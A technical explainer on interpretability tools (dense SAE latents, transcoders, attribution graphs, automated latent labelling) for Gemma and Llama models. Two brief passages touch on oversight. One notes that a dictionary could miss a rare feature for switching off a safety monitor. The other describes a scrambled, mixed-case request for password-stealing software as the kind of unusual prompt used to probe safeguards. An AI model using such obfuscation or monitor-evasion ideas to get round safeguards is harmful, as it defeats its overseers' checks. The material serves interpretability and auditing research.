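SAEs are meant to find rare features, but some latents, often called dense latents, are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents come from the model or from the training method. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number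 of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The dense latents therefore depend on something in the particular directions they span in the residual stream.

Sun and colleagues then looked for their roles in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the same model.

| Type of dense latent | What it follows | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentences and paragraphs before layer 10; whole texts throughout |
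| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers |
| Context | Which of the current text's topics is active | Middle layers |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of possible next tokens | Last layer |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Most layers |

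A model might need information about position on every token, for instance to judge when a sentence is likely to end. The context latents are harder to list. One pair at layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another.

Strengthening one member of this pair pushed the model's continuation towards the topic that the latent had marked in the same text. A language model acting as judge could usually match the continuation to a topic, and rated only 4% of cases unclear. When given examples from other texts, it rated 71% unclear. Such a latent may work as a temporary marker for whatever the text is about, in which case no fixed label can be right. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect some are blends of rarer features.

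A strong version of Google DeepMind's frequency penalty for Gemma Scope 2 eliminated dense latents, but the company doesn't report what happened to the information in them. If a signal is present on every token and each latent can fire on at most 10% of tokens, the dictionary needs at least ten latents to cover the signal. The latents must also respond to something else, such as the subject of the text, to divide the tokens between them. Each would then mix the dense signal with a rarer one.

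Training could also leave the signal in the error. Leaving out a signal that accounts for 2% of the variance raises FVU by 0.02, which a slightly higher L0 could offset. In a skip transcoder, the linear map could carry some of the signal without any latent for it. Sun and colleagues argue that their results give reason to doubt this kind of penalty, but their experiment doesn't show which of these outcomes occurs, because they erased the signal before training.

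To test whether the penalty on dense latents leaves their information in the reconstruction error, someone could train two dictionaries on the same layer of Gemma 3, one with the penalty and one without, and measure how well the penalised dictionary reconstructs the directions spanned by the other's dense latents. Without such a test, the lack of a position latent in Gemma Scope 2 wouldn't be evidence that Gemma 3 doesn't track position.

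### How a small error can hide a missing feature

Suppose we scale the activations to a total variance of 1. If a dictionary misses a feature that is present with strength s on a small share p of tokens, the omission adds about p × s² to FVU.

| Missing feature | Share of tokens | Strength | Added FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and strong | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Common and weak | 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.000004 |
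| Rare and strong | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.00000025 |

Missing the rare feature would raise the FVU from 0.2 to only 0.20000025, even if the feature represented an instruction to switch off a safety monitor. If the contributions of missing features simply add, 800,000 features of this size could account for an FVU of 0.2.

Delta loss would barely change either. If the omission raised the loss by 5 on each affected token, reducing the correct token's probability to less than 1% of its original value, the average loss would still rise by only 0.000005. Gemma Scope's evaluation sample of 2.1 million tokens would contain about two affected tokens.

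A dictionary can miss a weak feature even if the feature is common. If Gemma Scope's sparsity penalty λ were 0.001, training would not favor giving a latent to a feature with a strength below about 0.03, even one present on half of all tokens. Such a feature could still matter if later layers amplify it. Conversely, the entropy latents found by Sun and colleagues lie in a part of the residual stream that contributes much of the stream's length but has little direct effect on which token comes next.

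A single direction with very high variance can also make FVU misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But almost 99.9% of that variance lay along one direction, which the SAEs reconstructed nearly perfectly. They left 33.0% of the variance across all the other directions unexplained. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope may be less affected, because their training excluded the special tokens where activations are largest. Their FVU would still be worth recalculating without the direction of highest variance.

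Google DeepMind's open questions for Gemma Scope 2 include how much SAEs miss, how much this matters in practice, and whether researchers can find truly nonlinear features in the reconstruction error.

### Training a second dictionary on the error

If the error contains missing features, a second dictionary might learn them. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the one before, and sums their reconstructions. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) freezes a general SAE, trains a second one on the first's errors on specialised text, and uses both together. Because the original latents and their labels stay the same, this is a practical way to extend a published suite.

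Specialised text helps because it makes rare features more common. If the feature for switching off a monitor occurs once in 1,000 tokens of security reports, missing it adds 0.00025 to FVU there, a thousand times more than in general text. Training on those reports is therefore more likely to give the feature a latent. But the researcher has to know which field to collect text from, so this approach is better for checking a suspected gap than for finding an unexpected one.

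The second dictionary may also learn the first one's mistakes. In the earlier example, a latent with a threshold of 0.5 missed its feature when the feature's strength was 0.4. A dictionary trained on that error could learn another latent for the weak cases, and a researcher who combined the two lists would count one feature twice.

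## Attention, cross-layer computation and whole-model circuits

Gemma 2 2B might have latents for Dallas, Texas and Austin. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it could identify Texas first or use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The latents alone don't show which it does, so researchers trace how latents in one layer affect those in later layers and, eventually, the next token. Transcoders suit this tracing better than SAEs because they replace the non-linear MLPs between one layer's latents and the next.

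### Building a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method that most later work follows. They used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model, but the same steps work with one ordinary transcoder per layer, as in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For a single prompt, the steps are:

1. Run the original model and record every attention pattern, every MLP output, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations before each sublayer (normalisation).
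2. Replace every MLP with its transcoder's prediction.
3. At each layer and token, add back the error, meaning the true MLP output minus the prediction.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The result, called a local replacement model, by construction produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the transcoders are good. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also give an exact match, because the error would supply the entire MLP output.

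Freezing makes everything between latents linear. With its attention pattern fixed, a head takes a fixed share of the vector at an earlier token, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the vector at a later token. Doubling a latent's strength then doubles its direct effect on the raw score of any later latent.

### Attribution graphs

The researcher can now draw a graph, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likely next tokens. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. For ordinary transcoders, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out in a study of Gemma 3 4B, the edge from latent s to latent t is the source's strength times three factors:

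edge = aₛ × dₛᵀ J eₜ

Here aₛ is the strength of s, dₛ is its decoder direction, and eₜ is the encoder row of t. The matrix J sums every path from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

Suppose a Texas latent at the token "Dallas" has strength 2, and the target latent is at a later token. Only attention can carry information between tokens. If one head attends to "Dallas" with weight 0.5, and its matrix maps the Texas direction to a vector whose dot product with the target's encoder row is 0.6, this route contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If a second head contributes −0.1, the edge between the two latents is 0.5. A latent's raw score is the sum of all its incoming edges plus the encoder's constant.

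Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A path traced back from the output therefore stops at any error node it reaches, and the graph doesn't show what caused the error.

A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An earlier algorithm, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), avoided this by extending paths one step at a time and keeping only the few strongest at each length. That could discard a mechanism made up of many weak paths. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute each node's influence over all paths and prune afterwards. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

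B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output. The next table shows how the choice affects the graph for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
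| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. After pruning, the removed nodes also count as errors. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error.

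The two can differ a lot. If every node gets 80% of its input from latents and tokens, completeness is 0.8, but a path of three steps avoids errors only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. On a prompt about telephone interviews, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for the 18-layer model before pruning:

| Dictionaries | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

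Most of the gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. Repeating the calculation with these lengths gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported scores.

### From Dallas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open library that implements the method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. One demonstration runs Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", using a CLT of 2.5 million latents that Hanna and colleagues trained themselves.

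The published graph groups latents that seem to have the same function. A person chose the groups and wrote their labels after inspecting the graph. Five latents for capitals, in layers 1 to 15, are active at the word "capital", and two for states are active at "state". Six latents for Texas, in layers 4 to 20, are active at "Dallas". At the last token, "is", four latents stand for capital cities or for saying the name of one, and two more stand for a preposition followed by a place name. One of the Texas latents, at layer 20, is also active there. The model predicts "Austin" as the next token. Hanna and colleagues interpret this as a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

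To test the chain, they made a second graph, this time for the Oakland prompt, and found latents for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas latents at −4 times their strength and the California latents at 10 times their strength (presumably their strength on the Oakland prompt).

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | below 0.036 | 0.303 |
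| San | below 0.036 | 0.112 |

The figure with these probabilities gives a slightly different wording of the prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, changing a latent is almost certain to have the direct effects that its edges in the graph predict, because both come from the same linear weights. Effects further along the chain are the real test of the graph. The change from Austin to Sacramento is good evidence here, because pushing the model in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. It doesn't show that the six Texas latents are all the model uses to represent the state. The multipliers of −4 and 10 take the latents well outside their normal range, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that researchers need such large changes because the latents capture only part of the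 mechanism.

Hanna and colleagues report neither a completeness score nor a replacement score for this graph, and the shared view keeps only about 60% of the influence. Texas may therefore be one of several routes, and the published results don't show how much of the prediction depends on it.

The second demonstration uses Gemma Scope's own transcoders, so it bears more directly on the suite. The prompt is "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which Gemma 2 2B continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph has separate groups of latents for basketball and for Spanish or other non-English text. When the language latents were set to −2 times their strength, the model wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics" instead, so the change affected the language much more than the subject. The language group contains 13 latents from seven layers, which the suite lists separately but this analysis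 treats as one unit.

### What happens when every MLP is replaced

The local replacement model adds the errors back, so it can't show how well the transcoders work together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also ran the 18-layer model without adding the errors back or freezing anything, which meant each transcoder received activations that earlier transcoders had distorted.

Their largest CLT for this model, with 10 million latents, had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. Single-layer transcoders matched less often. They chose prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

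The evaluations of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope insert one dictionary at a time. Each narrow MLP-output SAE in Llama Scope raises the loss by 0.02 to 0.2. If these increases simply added up, inserting all 32 SAEs together would raise the loss by 0.64 to 6.4 and multiply perplexity by about 1.9 to 600. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could fall outside the range because one dictionary's error can cancel or amplify another's.

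In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the local replacement responds to changes as the original 18-layer model does. They made the same change to an activation in both and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the true effect. After several layers the match was much worse. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size could be completely wrong, perhaps because the normalisation factors were frozen. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones, although they reconstruct activations better.

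The graphs did better over short distances. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off latents one at a time and measured how much this changed later latents, over a range of three layers. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change (1 would mean the same order). Graphs therefore show fairly well which latents matter to each other, but they poorly predict the exact effect of changing an early latent on a much later layer.

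Unusual prompts are a problem, as well as long chains. In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for software that steals passwords, scrambling the letters of the request and mixing their case, and the model refuses. Almost every node at the scrambled words is an error node, so nobody can trace what activated the refusal latents. The training data presumably contained little text like this. An auditor looking for ways around a model's safeguards would use unusual prompts of this kind.

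### Why the model attends where it does

With the attention patterns frozen, a graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made the graph essentially useless. One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. The model probably did so partly by matching the second "Aunt" to the word before "Sally".

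The graphs do worse on multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a latent for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to search separately to find three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these were important.

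An explanation of the pattern has to start from how a head chooses. For two tokens with activations x and y, the head computes a score

score = xᵀ M y

where M is a matrix that depends on the head and on the distance between the tokens. The attention weight is proportional to e raised to the score. If residual-stream dictionaries express x and y as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with one latent from each token:

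score ≈ Σ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ)

where f and g are the strengths at the two tokens. Suppose a latent for "this word is Aunt" has strength 2 at the second "Aunt", a latent for "the previous word was Aunt" has strength 3 at "Sally", and dᵢᵀ M dⱼ for this pair is 0.5. The pair adds 3 to the score, which makes the weight on "Sally" about 20 times larger relative to other tokens. This would explain the attention as well as the copying.

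The drawback is the number of latent pairs. With 100 active latents at each token, one head has 10,000 latent pairs for each pair of tokens, and a 1,000-token prompt has about 500,000 token pairs. The computation that selects which token to attend to may also be spread over several heads, so that no single head makes sense alone. Reconstruction errors at both tokens also reduce how much of the attention score the latents explain. If the latents account for 80% of what matters at each token, and the shares multiply, pairs of latents account for only 64% of the score.

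*Tracing Attention Computation* (2025), by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, addresses this problem. According to Hanna and colleagues, it adds SAEs for attention or the residual stream to the graphs. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope already contain the residual-stream latents needed for an expansion into pairs.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that built Llama Scope, replaced the attention sublayer. Its low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), tested on Llama 3.1 8B, substitutes many simple heads for the original ones and keeps only a few active at each token. Lorsa does for attention what a transcoder does for an MLP, and it could help where several original heads carry out one function together. It also has the same problem as a transcoder, because the new heads might determine where to attend in a different way from the original ones.

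Both approaches have begun to reach ordinary users through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries and graphs. The site features an OpenMOSS project on circuit tracing with interpretable attention. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced circuit tracing with attention on the same site.

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, although these can explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model made up a fact requires knowing why the "unable to answer" latents were inactive, but a graph of active latents doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works if the researcher already suspects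 what is missing.

### Features built over several layers

CLTs are meant for features that a model spreads over several layers, a possibility known as cross-layer superposition. One reason to expect such features is that the norm of the residual stream often grows with every layer. The model rescales the stream before each sublayer, so a direction written early has less and less effect unless later layers add to it. Ameisen and colleagues found a clear case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph built with single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents. In the CLT's graph, latents at layer 1 replaced the whole path because each could write to all later layers.

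Google DeepMind compared the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and single-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, using the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". It ranked the latents in each graph by influence and counted how many were needed to reach a given share of the total. The CLT graph needed fewer than the single-layer graph, and a skip connection reduced the number for both. The technical paper reports that CLTs generally gave sparser graphs, but the plotted comparison covers only this prompt. Acronyms may also suit CLTs unusually well, because the model has to keep the initial letters available over many layers.

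Shorter graphs are easier to read and have fewer steps where an error could break the chain. But the CLT's graph may omit steps in the model's computation. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer graph showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other, while the CLT's graph showed neither step. If the model does work that way, the CLT's graph misrepresents it.

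The compute needed for training also limits the use of CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. They found that, with the same training compute, CLTs matched or outperformed single-layer transcoders, depending on the measure. Gemma Scope 2 has CLTs only for the two smallest models, so researchers studying a larger one with the suite have to use single-layer transcoders and group the repeated latents by hand.

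### Matching outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output, and there may be several ways to compute that output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with the same result. If a transcoder computes the output differently from the MLP, it can mislead researchers about how the MLP works. An SAE is less exposed to this problem because it only describes what an activation contains.

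Olah's example is a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. It handles each input separately, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on varied data learned the same solution. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest, until it made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder now learned an extra latent, with no counterpart in the original network, that recognised this data point and produced the whole answer at once.

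The sparsity penalty causes the transcoder to memorise the answer for the repeated data point, because memorising it activates only one latent on that point, while copying the network's method activates three. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often the data point occurred multiplied by how strongly training favoured sparsity.

A small change to the input reveals the difference. Suppose the memorising latent has strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated data point, it correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If x₁ falls to 0.9, the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent produces (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The reconstruction error on the original data would not reveal this mistake. Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations, so it also has the conditions for memorisation.

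One reply is that a language model may itself have memorised a famous quotation, in which case a latent for it would be faithful. Olah also argues that transcoders have limited room to diverge from the model, because each one replaces a single MLP and has to match the model's state before the next layer runs. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

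He also tried a remedy. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example above, it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere for the true network, but ones everywhere for the memorising latent. Comparing whole Jacobians would be too expensive, so Olah penalised the difference between their effects on random vectors v:

penalty = average of ‖J(MLP) v − J(transcoder) v‖²

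This removed the memorised latent, but the latents for the three separate inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian perfectly, since part of that Jacobian reflects interference between features in superposition. He describes the note as very preliminary.

The argument about limited room is weaker for CLTs, whose latents can write to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in a toy model that computes with Boolean values, so the correct circuit is known. CLTs could turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs.

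The Dallas example shows why this would lower the loss. If one MLP detects Dallas and writes Texas, and a later one detects Texas and writes Austin, faithful transcoders use two latents, one per step. A CLT can use a single latent for Dallas that writes Texas at the first layer and Austin at the second. Both layers' outputs are correct, and the penalty counts one active latent instead of two. The graph would then show Dallas leading directly to Austin, although the model goes through Texas. Replacing Texas with California between the two layers would expose the mistake, because it would change the model's answer but not the CLT's.

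Hanna and colleagues' graph was made with a CLT and still contains the Texas latents, so the shortcut can't have replaced the whole chain there. In other CLT graphs, though, a missing intermediate step is weak evidence that the model doesn't take one, because CLT training rewards leaving such steps out.

Replications provide some support for the method. Goodfire repeated circuit tracing on a simple mechanism and concluded that CLTs could find interesting structure with little guidance, but it also saw hints that different sparse models may break the same mechanism down differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's CLT case studies using the model's own neurons and obtained analogous results. Because neurons are part of the model, they can't introduce a mechanism of their own as a transcoder can, so the agreement makes it less likely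 that the circuit is an artifact of the CLT. It also suggests that some circuits can be found without any dictionary, although Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on all of their measures.

The quantitative faithfulness tests described here used Anthropic's models and toy networks. For Gemma, Hanna and colleagues report interventions on individual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both a model and its replacement, then compared the results layer by layer. Researchers could repeat this experiment on Gemma 2 2B with the published transcoders.

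### From one prompt to the whole model

Each attribution graph covers a single prompt. A whole-model circuit would have to hold for any text, so it can't depend on one prompt's attention patterns. The part of an edge that runs directly through the residual stream doesn't depend on them. For single-layer transcoders, this part equals the source feature's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder row. Ameisen and colleagues call this number a virtual weight.

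There are far too many virtual weights to inspect. Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 latents at each of 26 layers, which gives

325 × 16,384² ≈ 87 billion

weights, since there are 325 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer. Most of them probably mean nothing. The directions aren't perpendicular, so nearly every pair of latents has some connection by accident. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared the weights with about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one in a million, many of the positive weights linked latents that were never active together.

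They corrected for this by multiplying each weight by the source latent's average activation on tokens where the target is active, counting tokens more when the target is stronger. This sets accidental connections between latents that never occur together to zero. For a latent that leads the model to name a game, many more of the strongest connections made sense after the correction. But the correction also hides suppression, because if one latent always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together and their connection is removed, however important it is.

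Connections between latents are easier to interpret on a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 two-digit additions, kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of them, and could interpret most of the remaining connections. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed latents for sums ending in 5.

Language is less regular, and graphs for similar prompts may not share any latents. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents also became more specific as the dictionary grew. Combining the twelve graphs into one account of how the model writes "during" would mean deciding which latents play the same role. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine such graphs into a single mechanism for a task, and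 that people still do most of the grouping and labelling by hand.

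## How every latent is given a written label

The Dallas graph has about 20 latents, few enough for a person to read the text that activates each one and name it. The narrowest complete set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B has 26 × 3 × 16,384 = 1,277,952 latents. At one minute per latent, labelling them all would take a person more than ten years of full-time work, so researchers use language models to write the labels.

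### Explaining and simulating neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons, using GPT-4 to label about 300,000 of them in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describe how it works. An explainer model gets passages of text with the neuron's activation at every token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second model, the simulator, gets only the description and a passage, and predicts the activation at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

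Suppose a neuron's activations on the four words of "We flew to Paris" are 0, 0, 0 and 8. Given the label "French cities", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, which have a correlation of 1 with the true activations. Given the label "travel", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 10, and the correlation falls to 0.58.

Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and gave the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly. They found this worked better than using random passages. They also tried a more demanding score, replacing the neuron's true activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulator's predictions and measuring how much the model's output changed. This took too much compute to use widely, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

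Most of the labels scored poorly, which would be expected if most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders offered units that might be easier to describe, but there were many more of them than there were neurons.

### The pipeline for latents

The research group EleutherAI released an open pipeline for labelling latents in July 2024. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a more developed version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and apply it to Gemma Scope and other dictionaries.

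The first step is to run the model on a large sample of text and record where each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of general text, split into pieces of 256 tokens. In the 131K-wide dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of latents never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to what the dictionaries were trained on, these shares fell to 1% and 15%. The explainer has no examples to work from if a latent never fires, so the choice of text partly determines which latents can be labeled.

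The second step is to choose examples. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. Examples that activate the latent most strongly usually produce a narrow label, while examples from the whole range of activation strengths produce a broader one. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this label predicted the latent's activity better.

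For another latent, the strongest examples clearly concerned food and leftovers, but the explainer produced a vague label about prepositions and articles when given the wider selection. On average, though, the wider selection scored higher. The 32-token limit is a problem for both selections, because a latent that responds to an argument spanning several paragraphs may look meaningless in such short excerpts.

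In the third step, the pipeline prompts the explainer to write a short description of what the example passages have in common, ignoring uninformative ones. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens in each passage, and a list after the passage gives their activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the explainer. The pipeline then stores the description as the latent's label and tests it on other passages.

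### Scoring a label

A good label should let a reader distinguish passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A test that uses only activating passages can catch the narrow label but not the broad one.

Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced simulation with five other tests. Each uses a language model as the judge.

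| Test | What the judge receives | What the judge does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (the older method) | The label and a passage | Predicts the latent's strength at every token | Correlation with the true strengths |
| Detection | The label and five passages | Picks the passages that activate the latent | Share of correct answers |
| Fuzzing | The label and five passages with some tokens marked | Decides whether the marks fit the label | Share of correct answers |
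| Surprisal | The label, followed by a passage | Assigns a probability to the passage | How well the gain from the label separates active from inactive passages |
| Embedding | The label and the passages, each on its own | Turns each into a vector | How well similarity to the label separates active from inactive passages |
| Intervention | Text the model wrote with and without a change to the latent | Assigns a probability to the label | Rise in the label's log probability |

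Detection tests whether the label identifies the right kind of passage, and fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right tokens. EleutherAI made the incorrect examples for fuzzing by marking randomly chosen inactive tokens. Fuzzing is easier than simulation because the judge doesn't have to find the active tokens itself. For example, a label describing web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to work out which parts of each address activate the latent.

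Surprisal scoring measures how much more probable a passage becomes when the judge is given the label instead of a stock phrase, "Various unrelated sentences". The gain should be larger for passages that activate the latent. Embedding scoring uses the label as a search query, and the activating passages should rank near the top. A small model with 400 million parameters is enough for this. Both scores give the probability that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance.

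Those four tests only show whether a label predicts when a latent fires. Intervention scoring tests whether the label describes the latent's effect on the model's output:

S = average log p(label | altered text) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

The researcher changes the latent's strength while the model writes the altered text. If the judge finds the label ten times more probable after reading this text, S is ln 10, or about 2.3. A strong enough change could make the model repeat one word, and that text would be easy to label regardless of what the latent normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between changes of equal strength, which they measure by the KL divergence between the model's altered and ordinary predictions.

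*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had proposed a related test. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 1990 is", and one of its neurons is labeled as representing years. The researcher gives the neuron the activation it has on a prompt with a different year, then checks whether the answer changes to match.

### Labels based on a latent's effects

Some latents are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. OpenAI's shorter article on the 2023 neuron study gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The same text would activate this neuron whether it causes later layers to capitalize the next word or helps count sentences.

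The cheapest way to label a latent by its effects is to calculate which next tokens it promotes. If d is the latent's decoder direction and U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token, then

effect on token scores = U d

One latent in a Pythia model fired on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern, but the tokens it promoted most included "her", "she" and "herself". After EleutherAI gave it a list of these tokens, the explainer changed the latent's label to mention female pronouns.

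Neuronpedia lists these effects for the latents in the suites. Latent 11,515 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, in the 16K-wide residual-stream dictionary, has an effect of 0.98 on the token "labels". If later layers and the final rescaling changed nothing, raising the latent's strength by 1 would multiply the odds of "labels" relative to an unaffected token by about 2.7. Nine of the latent's ten most promoted tokens are forms of "label" and the other is an odd string, so the list alone is enough to label this latent.

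In other cases the two kinds of evidence differ. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma Scope 2 latent "documentation links and related topics". The latent makes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" more likely and "documentation" less likely. It may respond to links on a documentation site and help predict the titles that follow them.

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a labelling method for Neuronpedia that gives the explainer the promoted tokens, the tokens with the strongest activations, and the tokens that come right after those. The tokens that come after are useful for labelling latents that predict a specific word. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the older method labelled a transcoder latent "citation numbers", while the new one labelled it "say 8" because the next token was always "8". The promoted tokens didn't help because they were unrelated to the number.

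Lin ran this method on the Gemma Scope transcoders at layers 16 to 25, the last ten layers of the model. In earlier layers, U d is a poorer guide to what a latent does, because much of the latent's effect passes through later attention sublayers and MLPs. To include those indirect effects, a researcher can increase the latent's activation while the model runs, compare the next-token probabilities with the unaltered model's, and give the explainer the tokens whose probabilities rose the most. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although the text that activates the latent has no simple description.

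### What Neuronpedia holds

Neuronpedia has entries for latents from all three suites. An entry can hold several labels, each with the name of the model and method that produced it. Users can request a new label from a model of their choice.

For Gemma Scope, *Making LLMs Explainable* (an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the automatic labels. Some latents have since received more. The entry for latent 11,515 has three:

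| Explainer | Label |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | references to labels and labeling in content |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | "label" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | label and labels |

The GPT-4o mini label comes from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, which adapts the method of Bills and colleagues. The other two labels come from a newer method that also gives the explainer the ten tokens the latent promotes most.

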